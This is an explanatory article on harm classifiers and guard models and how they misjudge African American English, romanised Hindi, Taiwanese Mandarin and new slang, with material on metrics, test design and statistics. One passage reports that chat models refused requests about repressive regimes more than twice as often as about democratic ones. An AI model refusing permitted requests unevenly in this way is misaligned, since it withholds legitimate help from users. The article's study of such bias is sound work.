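# Harm classifiers on dialects, low-resource languages and new slang

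## What harm classifiers do and how language changes around them

A harm classifier is a system trained to detect harmful text. News sites use harm classifiers on reader comments, social media companies use them on posts, and AI companies use them on chatbot prompts and responses. Developers also use them to filter the training data for new language models. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for rudeness and abuse, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

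Harm classifiers learn from examples, most of which are in standard English from a particular few years. They also check messages written in African American English (AAE, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use), Hindi in Latin letters, Taiwanese Mandarin, and slang newer than the examples. As a result, they flag harmless speech as harmful and let harmful speech through.

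### Five kinds of system

The simplest method is a keyword list, where a program flags any message that contains a listed word. The program is not trained, so it is a harm classifier only in a loose sense, but it is a useful baseline because it responds only to wording. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a list drawn from HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words in more than fifty languages. The list matched nothing in Hindi test messages written in Latin letters, because its Hindi entries are in the native script. It flagged none of the harmless messages and missed every case of implicit hate, which is hateful text with no slur, profanity or open insult.

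Toxicity scorers, of which Perspective is the best known, are trained on comments that people have rated. As Rieder and Skop (2021) describe in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Perspective takes a string of text and returns a probability score for each of several attributes, and the site that sent the text decides how to use the scores. A site might hold high-scoring comments for a moderator or warn commenters before they post. The main attribute is toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective also scores insult, threat, profanity and identity attack.

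A guard model is a language model trained to label requests to another model, or that model's replies, as safe or unsafe. It checks requests before they reach the chatbot, and if it labels one unsafe, the operator can block it or show a warning. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes several guard models, which differ in what they return. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict and names one of 14 hazard categories. ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a text and a written policy and gives the probability that the text breaks the policy. WildGuard gives three yes-or-no answers and no category, so a user who disagrees with a verdict cannot see which rule produced it.

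General language models can also classify messages for harm without special training. The operator puts the rules and the message in a prompt and asks whether the message breaks the rules. The operator can change a rule by editing the prompt, while a toxicity scorer would have to be retrained on new ratings.

Lastly, a chat model makes a harm judgement whenever it refuses a request, even without a separate classifier. Sabadin and colleagues point out that refusal and moderation both depend on a model recognising harm in the language of the input. However, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) observe in *TWGuard* that a chat model can answer a sensitive question with a neutral account of several views, while most guards must pick one of two labels. Refusals can also depend on something other than harm. The Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's content decisions, tested models from five companies. Criticising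 a government is much the same act whichever government it is, but the models refused requests about repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026).

### From rated comments to a flag

For Perspective's toxicity data, Jigsaw showed each comment to between 3 and 10 raters and asked whether it was toxic. The share who said yes became the label. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, a system trained on the data might predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement among raters on 85% of comments, so the labels reflect opinion more than measurement.

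Training then adjusts the system's internal weights until its scores come close to the labels. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a version of Perspective trained on 38 million labelled records, with a heavy skew towards English. Its training minimised a quantity called cross-entropy loss. For a comment with label $y$ and score $s$, both between 0 and 1, the loss is

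$$L = -\left[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right].$$

If a comment's label is 0.7, the loss is smallest when the score is also 0.7. The loss doesn't measure how a comment affects people. Using any feature of the text that helps predict the raters' votes will lower it, whether that feature is a threat, a swear word, a spelling or the name of a group. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because abusive comments in the training data often mentioned gay people, so the word "gay" helped predict a toxic label.

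Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, explained early on that the model scored a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. The group warned that the model would miss patterns of toxicity it had not seen and wrongly identify comments as toxic when they resembled earlier toxic ones.

A classifier flags a text when its score is above a threshold. The border between flagged and unflagged texts is called the decision boundary. Training shapes the scores, and the operator sets the boundary by choosing the threshold. Jigsaw's notes for developers, reproduced on the site of the moderation tool ModsysML, list thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 for people studying harassment and 0.9 or 0.95 for people removing toxic text from training data. In the same notes, Jigsaw advises against fully automated moderation.

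Calibration is how well a classifier's scores match real rates of harm. A Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of similar comments are harmful, Hartmann and colleagues explain, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real forum. If calibration differs between languages, the same threshold means different things in each. Sabadin and colleagues ran an open multilingual toxicity classifier on harmless messages that share words or topics with hate. The typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 42% of the harmless French messages and 58% of the Portuguese ones, while it missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese.

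### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it does not flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Neither rate means much alone. A classifier that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of 0% but misses every harmful text, which is why the keyword list's low false-positive rate for Hindi speakers was misleading.

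Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, here 80%, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The classifier flagged only one harmless message in ten, but harmless messages are so much more numerous that more than half of the flags in the table are mistakes.

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, their harmonic mean:

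$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For the table, F1 is 0.59. If half of the 1,000 messages were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, the same classifier would have a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.84. In real traffic, harmful messages tend to be a small share. Chu and colleagues built their Taiwanese dataset to resemble real use, and about 7% of its prompts are unsafe. At that proportion, the classifier's F1 would be about 0.52. F1 scores from two languages are comparable only if harm is about equally common in both test sets, and often it is not.

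AUC depends on neither the threshold nor the proportion of harmful texts. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Computing it properly requires the classifier's scores. If a system answers only yes or no, and ties count as half, AUC equals the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that the system doesn't flag. For the table, that is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

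AUC helps to show whether a classifier's errors come from how it ranks messages or from its threshold. If a classifier has a high AUC in some language but bad error rates, it ranks the messages well and the threshold is in the wrong place. If the AUC is near 0.5, the ranking is about as good as chance, and no threshold will help.

### When the language moves

Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a classifier was trained on and those it meets in use. It comes in two forms, and a little notation keeps them apart. Write $x$ for a text and $y$ for its correct label. The joint distribution of the two splits into a product,

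$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

where $P(x)$ is how often each wording turns up and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely a text with that wording is to be harmful.

A change of dialect or language alters $P(x)$. The message's surface form (its words, spelling, grammar, script and language) is new to the classifier, but its function, such as threatening, insulting or joking, is the same, so a threat in AAE or Hausa should still be labeled a threat. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. They also report that Perspective over-flagged AAE. The correct label stays the same only if the function does. A careless translation can turn an insult into a mild remark, and then the score should change.

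When a word acquires a new meaning, $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. For example, the name of a fruit might become an insult for an ethnic group over a year or so. A sentence that raters correctly labeled harmless in the training data would then be abusive, with no change to its wording. A classifier that had learned the old meanings perfectly would still get this wrong, as would a person who had been away for the year, so this kind of error is weak evidence of shallow learning. A newly coined word for an old insult poses a different problem. The message means the same thing as earlier abusive messages, but the classifier can infer the new word's meaning only from the surrounding text.

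The right label for a text can depend on place as well as time. Chu and colleagues give the example of the Mandarin word 媳婦, which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. They add that prompts about same-sex marriage may call for different labels in Taiwan and Singapore. In that case, the local standard of harm differs, although the words mean the same thing in both places.

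Sometimes the text alone does not determine the correct label. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" from an unknown adult, and then from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A system that receives only those words must give both messages the same score, however well it is trained.

All of these cases raise the question of whether the classifier has learned what harm is or what harmful examples in its training data looked like. The two kinds of learning give the same answers on messages that resemble the training data, so high accuracy on a test set from the same source cannot distinguish them. Tests on dialect, translation and new slang can distinguish them, because these change how a message looks while a reader can still work out what it does.

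### The end of Perspective

Much of the evidence on this question concerns Perspective, a Jigsaw service whose last day will be 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and they have saved its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to look up those scores after the shutdown, but they won't be able to use Perspective to score new text.

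Perspective changed even before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained it without giving the versions numbers. When researchers ran RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of test prompts, through a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A bias measured in the 2019 model may therefore not be present in later versions.

Platforms are turning to language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages, and that can understand regional code words, emoji and slang. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models have already replaced roughly half of the company's human moderation requests, and Meta trains them on past decisions by human reviewers. Meta reports that the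 models make 13% fewer mistakes than people do. But Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) recounts that employees told the *Guardian* the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be true, since 13% is an average, which can improve while some languages get worse.

Older findings therefore need rechecking on the newer systems. They may hold more often than the change of technology would suggest, because developers used the old scorers to help make the data for the new ones. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to filter training text for their language models. For their 2026 guard model, Chu and colleagues used Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service to choose which Taiwanese prompts human annotators should examine, and they took further safe examples from the prompts that scored low. Any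 harmful prompt that both services missed could have entered the training data as a safe one.

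## Designing a test that separates meaning from wording

A tester can find out whether a classifier responds to meaning or wording by changing one and holding the other fixed. A meaning-preserving pair is two texts with the same meaning but different wording, such as a threat in standard English and the same threat in African American English. The classifier should give both the same label. A contrast pair is two texts with similar wording but different meanings, such as an insult and a complaint about that insult, and the classifier should label them differently.

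### Why one kind of pair is not enough

The usual score for meaning-preserving pairs is the label-flip rate, the share of pairs in which the classifier's label changes. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, define it for $N$ pairs of sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ as

$$\text{label-flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}_i(s_1) \neq \hat{y}_i(s_2)\right),$$

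where $\hat{y}_i(s)$ is the classifier's label for that sentence of pair $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

The formula doesn't use the correct label. This makes the test easier to run, because nobody has to decide whether the sentences are harmful, but a classifier can get a perfect score by giving every input the same label. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced older words with newly coined ones in 341 sentences, four models never changed their label, and three of those four had given every sentence the same label.

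Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran into the same problem in *Guarding the Meaning* when they trained guard models to give paraphrases similar scores. Training each model towards the average score of a set of paraphrases made flips between safe and unsafe rare. This was partly because the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy on a separate safety test fell.

Contrast pairs catch this kind of failure. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), call a model consistent on a set of similar texts only if it labels every one correctly. By this measure, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores zero on contrast pairs, and one that flips a coin scores 25%.

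Contrast pairs are not enough either. Take a toy classifier that flags any message containing the word "stupid" and no others.

| Pair | Correct labels | Toy classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are stupid" / "You're so stupid" | Same | Flags both | Pass |
| "You are stupid" / "You have no brain" | Same | Flags only the first | Fail |
| "You are stupid" / "You are clever" | Different | Flags only the first | Pass |
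| "You are stupid" / "Nobody should call you stupid" | Different | Flags both | Fail |

A tester who used only the top and bottom rows would find a label-flip rate of 0% and a contrast score of 0%. Using only the two middle rows would give 100% on both measures. A meaning-preserving pair is informative if it removes the cue the classifier might be using, and a contrast pair is informative if it keeps that cue, so the tester needs a guess about what the cue is.

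Improving a classifier on one test can also make it worse on the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied inputs crafted to fool classifiers. Defences that made a classifier less sensitive to meaningless changes also made it less accurate on small changes that altered the correct label.

Some developers now train on contrast pairs as well. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt in its guard model's training data with a harmless one on the same topic that shares as much vocabulary as possible, so that only the intent differs. A model trained this way may do well on other pairs built by the same method, so testers should write new ones independently.

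How the pairs are built usually matters more than whether the tester scores them jointly. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested this on film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the opinion. DeepSeek Flash, a current language model, classified 95.5% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones correctly. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right 87.9% of the time, and it did so 87.7% of the time. But with accuracies that high, the joint figure had to lie between 87.5% and 92.0%, however the errors were related. Joint scoring is more informative for a weak classifier, such as a toy one that labels texts harmful if they contain "stupid" and harmless otherwise. If half of the contrast pairs contained "stupid" in both texts and half in neither, it would label half of the harmful texts and half of the harmless texts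 correctly, the same accuracy expected from guessing, but it would never get a whole pair right.

Flip rates from different papers are not always comparable. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on paraphrased chatbot replies and counted a whole set of paraphrases as flipped if even one got a different label from the original. If each paraphrase had an independent 3% chance of flipping, a set of 15 would count as flipped 37% of the time. When a model confidently scored the original reply as unsafe, 36% to 75% of sets flipped, depending on the model, compared with under 1% when it confidently scored the original as safe.

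The paraphrases also have to mean the same thing. In an example from the same work, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are refusals, but the second also describes the conversation as unsafe, so a strict reader might reject the pair. Pinneri and Louizos used one small language model both to write most of their paraphrases and to check them, which is quick but leaves some doubt about borderline cases. For dialects and translations, someone who speaks both varieties should check the pairs.

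### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a public set of test messages for English hate speech classifiers. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff from 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that classifiers flag people who quote abuse to object to it.

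The result was 29 tests, 18 of which cover ways of expressing hate, including threats, slurs and misspellings. The other 11 cover harmless messages that resemble hate, such as counter-speech (replies that challenge hate, often by quoting it), negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") and reclaimed slurs. The team left out humour because people disagree too much about which jokes are hateful.

Most of the messages come from templates with a blank for one of seven groups. "I hate immigrants" is a hateful case, and "I love immigrants" is its harmless contrast. Sabadin and colleagues picked out another pair from the suite, in which "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless and "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful. Five trained annotators labelled every message. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the message and everything else from its template.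 That left 3,728 messages.

In December 2020 and January 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested four systems. Two were copies of BERT, an early language model, each trained on a different collection of labelled tweets. The others were Perspective and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The table gives the percentage of messages each system labelled correctly.

| System | Reclaimed slurs (81 messages) | Harmless profanity (100) | All hateful messages (2,563) |
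|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first tweet collection | 39.5 | 99.0 | 75.5 |
| BERT, second tweet collection | 33.3 | 100.0 | 65.5 |
| Perspective | 28.4 | 98.0 | 89.5 |
| SiftNinja | 18.5 | 100.0 | 9.0 |

All four systems correctly classified harmless swearing, as in "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here", but none did so reliably for harmless uses of slurs. SiftNinja flagged so little that it passed nearly all of the harmless tests, yet it flagged four in five reclaimed slurs. The results also varied by word. One copy of BERT was right about 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of a racial slur, and the other was wrong about all of them. There were only 19 such messages, but the two copies had the same architecture, so the difference probably came from the tweets they were trained on.

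These results are out of date. Wang and Song tested four current language models in September 2026, and all four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful texts a system flags and the share of harmless texts it does not flag. Reclaimed slurs remain a weak point, though. They accounted for many of the remaining false positives on messages about Black and gay people. Chance and Chang also found that no moderator they tested reliably agreed with community members about reclaimed slurs in social media posts. Open models were weaker a year earlier. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 mislabelled 71% of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs.

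A high score on HateCheck is weaker evidence than a low one. Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a test shows only that one weakness is absent. The messages average nine words, lack surrounding conversation and are not updated as slang changes. They have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), by Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, extended the design to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research wrote its 36,582 messages, starting from the English ones but adapting idioms, slurs and target groups to each language. Three annotators reviewed each message. The Hindi messages are in Latin letters, as is much of the Hindi online. The team left out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent,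 so this suite has no counterpart to HateCheck's best-known result. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), by Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, applies the same approach to Southeast Asian languages, including Tagalog and Thai.

Because the messages are not translations of each other, a difference between two languages may come from the messages instead of the classifier. Differences between messages can also distort comparisons within English. Wang and Song found that GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of harmless messages about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When they compared only identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Most of the original difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Identical templates solve this within one language, but translating them literally would bring back the unnatural wording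 that the multilingual team was trying to avoid.

### Five explanations for a failure

A classifier can fail a pair for at least five reasons, and reliance on wording is only one of them.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on surface cues | The classifier flags harmless texts that contain a certain word, spelling or group name, and misses harmful texts without it | Remove or swap the cue and keep the function |
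| Weak comprehension of the language | Errors on plain threats as well as on look-alikes, and on questions that have nothing to do with harm | Ask what the message means, or supply a good translation |
| Poor calibration | Good ranking, but too many flags or too many misses at the usual threshold | Choose a new threshold on separate data |
| Disputed labels | Native speakers reject the official label, and unrelated systems make the same "errors" | Collect more judgements and state the definition |
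| Context missing from the text | People who see only the text disagree or guess | Show people and the classifier who is speaking to whom |

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested whether five commercial moderation services relied on surface cues. They swapped the names of groups in neutral sentences and compared the scores. The sentences were harmless whichever group they named, so any difference in score had to come from the name. They concluded that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate.

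Reliance on surface cues is hard to distinguish from weak comprehension, because a classifier that cannot follow a sentence's grammar has only the words it recognises to go on. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues trained a multilingual classifier on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, then tested it on all ten languages in their test. In Hindi, it caught 84% of direct threats, but it also flagged 60% of positive statements about protected groups and 90% of messages that negated a hateful statement. A classifier that flags so much will catch most threats whether or not it understands them. To show that a classifier understands a language, a tester would have to test it on something other than harm.

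Disputed labels can make a classifier look worse than it is. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck messages that all four of their models got wrong, compared with about 3 expected if the models' errors were independent. Of these, 24 abused an individual or a group without protected status, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such messages non-hateful under its definition of hate, but the models classified them as hateful. If an operator's rules forbid all abuse, the models would be right to flag them.

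Giving models the definition can test whether a disagreement about definitions explains their errors. Wang and Song did this for another error. Swapping only the name of the group changed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of hateful templates, depending on the model, and most of the excess misses concerned women. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, often giving the reason that they expressed personal dislike. HateCheck's definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt reduced the excess only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The main problem was therefore neither the definition nor the rest of the wording, which was identical across groups.

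Any test made up of isolated messages is limited by missing context. The message asking a child to keep a chat secret is one example. Reclaimed slurs are another common one, because the same post can be friendly or hostile depending on who wrote it. In the collection that Chance and Chang used, annotators from the community were asked to suppose that the writer belonged to the group. A classifier that receives only the post lacks that information, so its disagreement with the annotators may not show that it misread the words.

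### Thresholds, ranking and native speakers

Error rates at a single threshold can hide why a classifier fails. The audit by Hartmann and colleagues includes an example from ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without using slurs. Half of the test sample was hateful.

| Service | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Miss rate | AUC |
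|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 61.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 |
| Google Natural Language | 62.7% | 39.1% | 35.5% | 0.65 |

The two services were almost equally accurate, but their errors had different causes. Perspective ranked hateful statements above harmless ones fairly well but flagged very few of the hateful ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Google's service ranked the statements poorly, so a different threshold would mostly have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

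The same thing can happen between languages. The multilingual classifier that Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues trained flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Polish and Spanish. They suggest that multilingual models may need different calibration for each language. A tester who compares error rates at one threshold could easily mistake this for a difference in comprehension. But calibration is partly related to the other causes. Pinneri and Louizos found that training guard models to treat paraphrases alike also reduced their calibration error, by up to 40%.

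AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an AUC of 0.80 might be poor on easy messages and excellent on ambiguous ones. Sabadin and colleagues propose comparing it with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers on the same messages. The two numbers are on the same scale because AUC equals balanced accuracy when answers are yes or no. This baseline reflects how difficult the messages are in each language, and it doesn't require a classifier to do better than a person.

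The comparison slightly favours the classifier, because its AUC takes account of the whole ranking, while a person's score depends on one set of yes-or-no decisions. A classifier usually scores lower when judged at a single threshold. In the eleven-language experiment by Sabadin and colleagues, AUC was at least as high as balanced accuracy at the threshold in use for 42 of 44 combinations of system and language. A classifier that falls short of native speakers on AUC would therefore usually do even worse in operation.

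A human baseline is only as good as its annotations. English HateCheck kept only messages whose labels most annotators had confirmed, which guarantees a high human score. The multilingual suite kept every message. In French, annotators called 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful, so a classifier could match them without doing well. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the French cases are contested. But the suite's language experts reviewed disagreements across the ten languages and blamed most of them on annotators who had not followed the guidelines. Under either explanation, matching the French annotators is weak evidence that a classifier understands function.

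AUC also compares each harmful message with all the harmless ones, not only with its own look-alike. A classifier could get a good AUC because the harmful messages happen to differ from the harmless ones in topic or length. If the pairs are properly matched, a tester can also report how often the harmful message scores higher than its look-alike, which removes the effect of most of these differences.

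The three people who wrote this proposal all work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, and they acknowledge an interest in having others adopt their approach. Their statistical argument about gaps between languages does not depend on that interest and is simple enough to check by hand.

### How large a gap chance produces

A common way to summarise a multilingual test is to report the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. Sabadin and colleagues want developers to report this gap as a main result. They also show that the gap will be large even if a classifier serves every language equally well.

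Suppose that a tester compares ten languages or dialects with 100 messages each, and that the classifier's true error rate is 10% in all of them. The number of errors in one variety will average 10, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3.$$

An observed error rate of 7% or 13% would therefore be unremarkable. But the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of the ten observed rates. For ten draws from a normal distribution, the expected difference is about 3.08 standard deviations, which here is about 9.2 percentage points (3.08 × 3). Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues give the same figure. The test might therefore show an error rate of 6% for one variety and 15% for another, even if the classifier's true error rate is the same for both.

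For $K$ varieties with $n$ messages each and a true error rate $p$, the expected gap is roughly

$$d_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $d_K$ is about 1.13 for two varieties, 2.33 for five, 3.08 for ten and 3.73 for twenty. Comparing more languages makes the gap larger, and halving it takes four times as many messages. The simulated gaps at a 10% error rate, in percentage points, are:

| Varieties compared | 100 messages each | 200 messages each | 400 messages each | 800 messages each |
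|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Other summaries have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures of disparity between groups are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, the excess is exactly the average sampling variance of the groups' error rates. In the example with ten varieties, the measured variance would average 9 squared percentage points even though the true variance is zero.

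A bootstrap does not fix this. The tester repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results to see how much the gap varies, but each new sample adds noise to results that are already noisy, and the measured gap can never be negative. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the bootstrap's 95% interval never included zero when the true gap was zero, and it included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time. To estimate the variance, Lum and colleagues subtract the noise from both the original sample and the resampling. After this correction, a disparity in a real dataset no longer looked statistically significant.

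Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test for the gap. The tester shuffles the results among the languages, keeping the number of messages in each language the same, and recalculates the gap. The average gap over several thousand shuffles is the gap to expect if the classifier worked equally well in every language. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one gives a p-value. The tester should report the observed and expected gaps, along with each language's error rate, number of messages and Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for small samples. For Perspective's 23 correct answers on 81 reclaimed slurs, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 20% to 39%.

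That interval is still too narrow if the messages are near-copies of each other. A classifier tends to get all the messages that share a template right or all of them wrong, so the tester should shuffle whole templates instead of single messages. Multilingual HateCheck has about 140 messages of implicit hate per language, but they come from only about 20 templates. Sabadin and colleagues found that the shared templates made the gap expected by chance 1.7 times as large, as if there were only about a third as many independent messages.

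If the usual error rate is 10%, a tester needs about 200 independent messages per variety to have an 80% chance of detecting one variety with an error rate 10 points higher. This number is roughly the same for 5, 10 or 20 varieties. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 messages per variety. The tester needs separate samples of this size for harmful and harmless messages, and for each type of harm reported. Testing ten languages for a single type of harm would therefore take 4,000 messages to find a 10-point difference in both false-positive and miss rates, or 16,000 to find a 5-point difference. The individual tests in HateCheck contain 30 to 189 messages.

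## Testing toxicity classifiers on African American English

In African American English (AAE), the verb "be" in "I be tripping" marks a habit, and "she a nurse" is a complete sentence. Many African Americans don't use AAE, or use it only in some settings, and some people who are not African American use it. AAE is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain why classifiers misread it, as Sabadin and colleagues argue.

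Much of the later work builds on *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by Sap, Card and colleagues (2019). They measured how strongly the use of AAE correlated with tweets being labeled harmful in two Twitter datasets, then trained classifiers on those datasets to see whether they reproduced the correlation. They also tested experimentally whether annotators judge tweets differently when they know the dialect.

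### Estimating a tweet's dialect

Twitter doesn't record users' dialects, so Sap and colleagues used an estimator from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett and colleagues took 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent in 2013 by 2.8 million people in the United States. They matched each tweet's location to a census area, typically of 600 to 3,000 people. For each user $u$, they then averaged the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the areas the user tweeted from to get four proportions $\pi_u$.

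The model treats each tweet as a mixture of four vocabularies, one for each group. In symbols, for message $m$ and its words $w_t$,

$$\theta_m \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha\,\pi_u), \qquad z_t \sim \theta_m, \qquad w_t \sim \phi_{z_t}.$$

The mixture $\theta_m$ tends to resemble the demographics of the user's neighbourhoods, and $\alpha$ sets how closely. Each word is drawn from one of the four vocabularies, $z_t$, with word frequencies $\phi_{z_t}$. The fitting procedure estimates the mixtures and vocabularies together, without using word order. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low AAE score if its words are more typical of other groups.

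The estimator picks up real features of AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that linguists had linked to AAE pronunciation, and 30 were at least as common in the AAE vocabulary as in the others. "Talmbout", for "talking about", was about 810 times as common. The scores also tracked grammar, although the model looks only at single words. The habitual "be" was 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with high AAE scores as in "white-aligned" tweets, those by users with high white scores. But some of the words most typical of the AAE vocabulary were respelled swear words. A toxicity classifier may react to the same words, so part of any link between "AAE" and "toxic" could come from how the estimator works.

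### The two datasets

Thomas Davidson and colleagues released the first dataset in 2017. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online hate speech database, and had at least three crowdworkers label each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues released the second, of about 100,000 tweets, in 2018. They started from a random sample and added tweets that contained Hatebase terms and had a negative tone. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

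In the Davidson dataset, the correlation between a tweet's AAE probability and the label "offensive" was 0.42, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. In the Founta dataset, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. The hate labels correlated much more weakly with AAE probability, at −0.06 in Davidson and 0.14 in Founta.

Sap and colleagues tested whether any single word explained the correlations between AAE and labels such as "hateful". For each word, they removed every tweet containing it and recalculated the correlations, and all but one held up. The correlation between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta dataset fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing the n-word ending in "-a", a form many African Americans use casually for a friend or for anyone.

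### What the trained classifiers did

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. The table shows the network's errors per 1,000 tweets.

| Training data | Error | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Called "offensive", per 1,000 tweets with another label | 463 | 90 |
| Davidson | Called harmless, per 1,000 tweets with a harmful label | 11 | 79 |
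| Founta | Called "abusive", per 1,000 tweets with another label | 260 | 45 |
| Founta | Called harmless, per 1,000 tweets labelled abusive, hateful or spam | 42 | 305 |

If "not offensive" meant "harmless", the first classifier would wrongly flag 463 of every 1,000 harmless AAE tweets and 90 of every 1,000 harmless white-aligned tweets. The second would wrongly flag 260 and 45. However, the second classifier missed more abuse, hate and spam in white-aligned tweets, letting through 305 of every 1,000 that annotators had given those labels, compared with 42 of every 1,000 for AAE.

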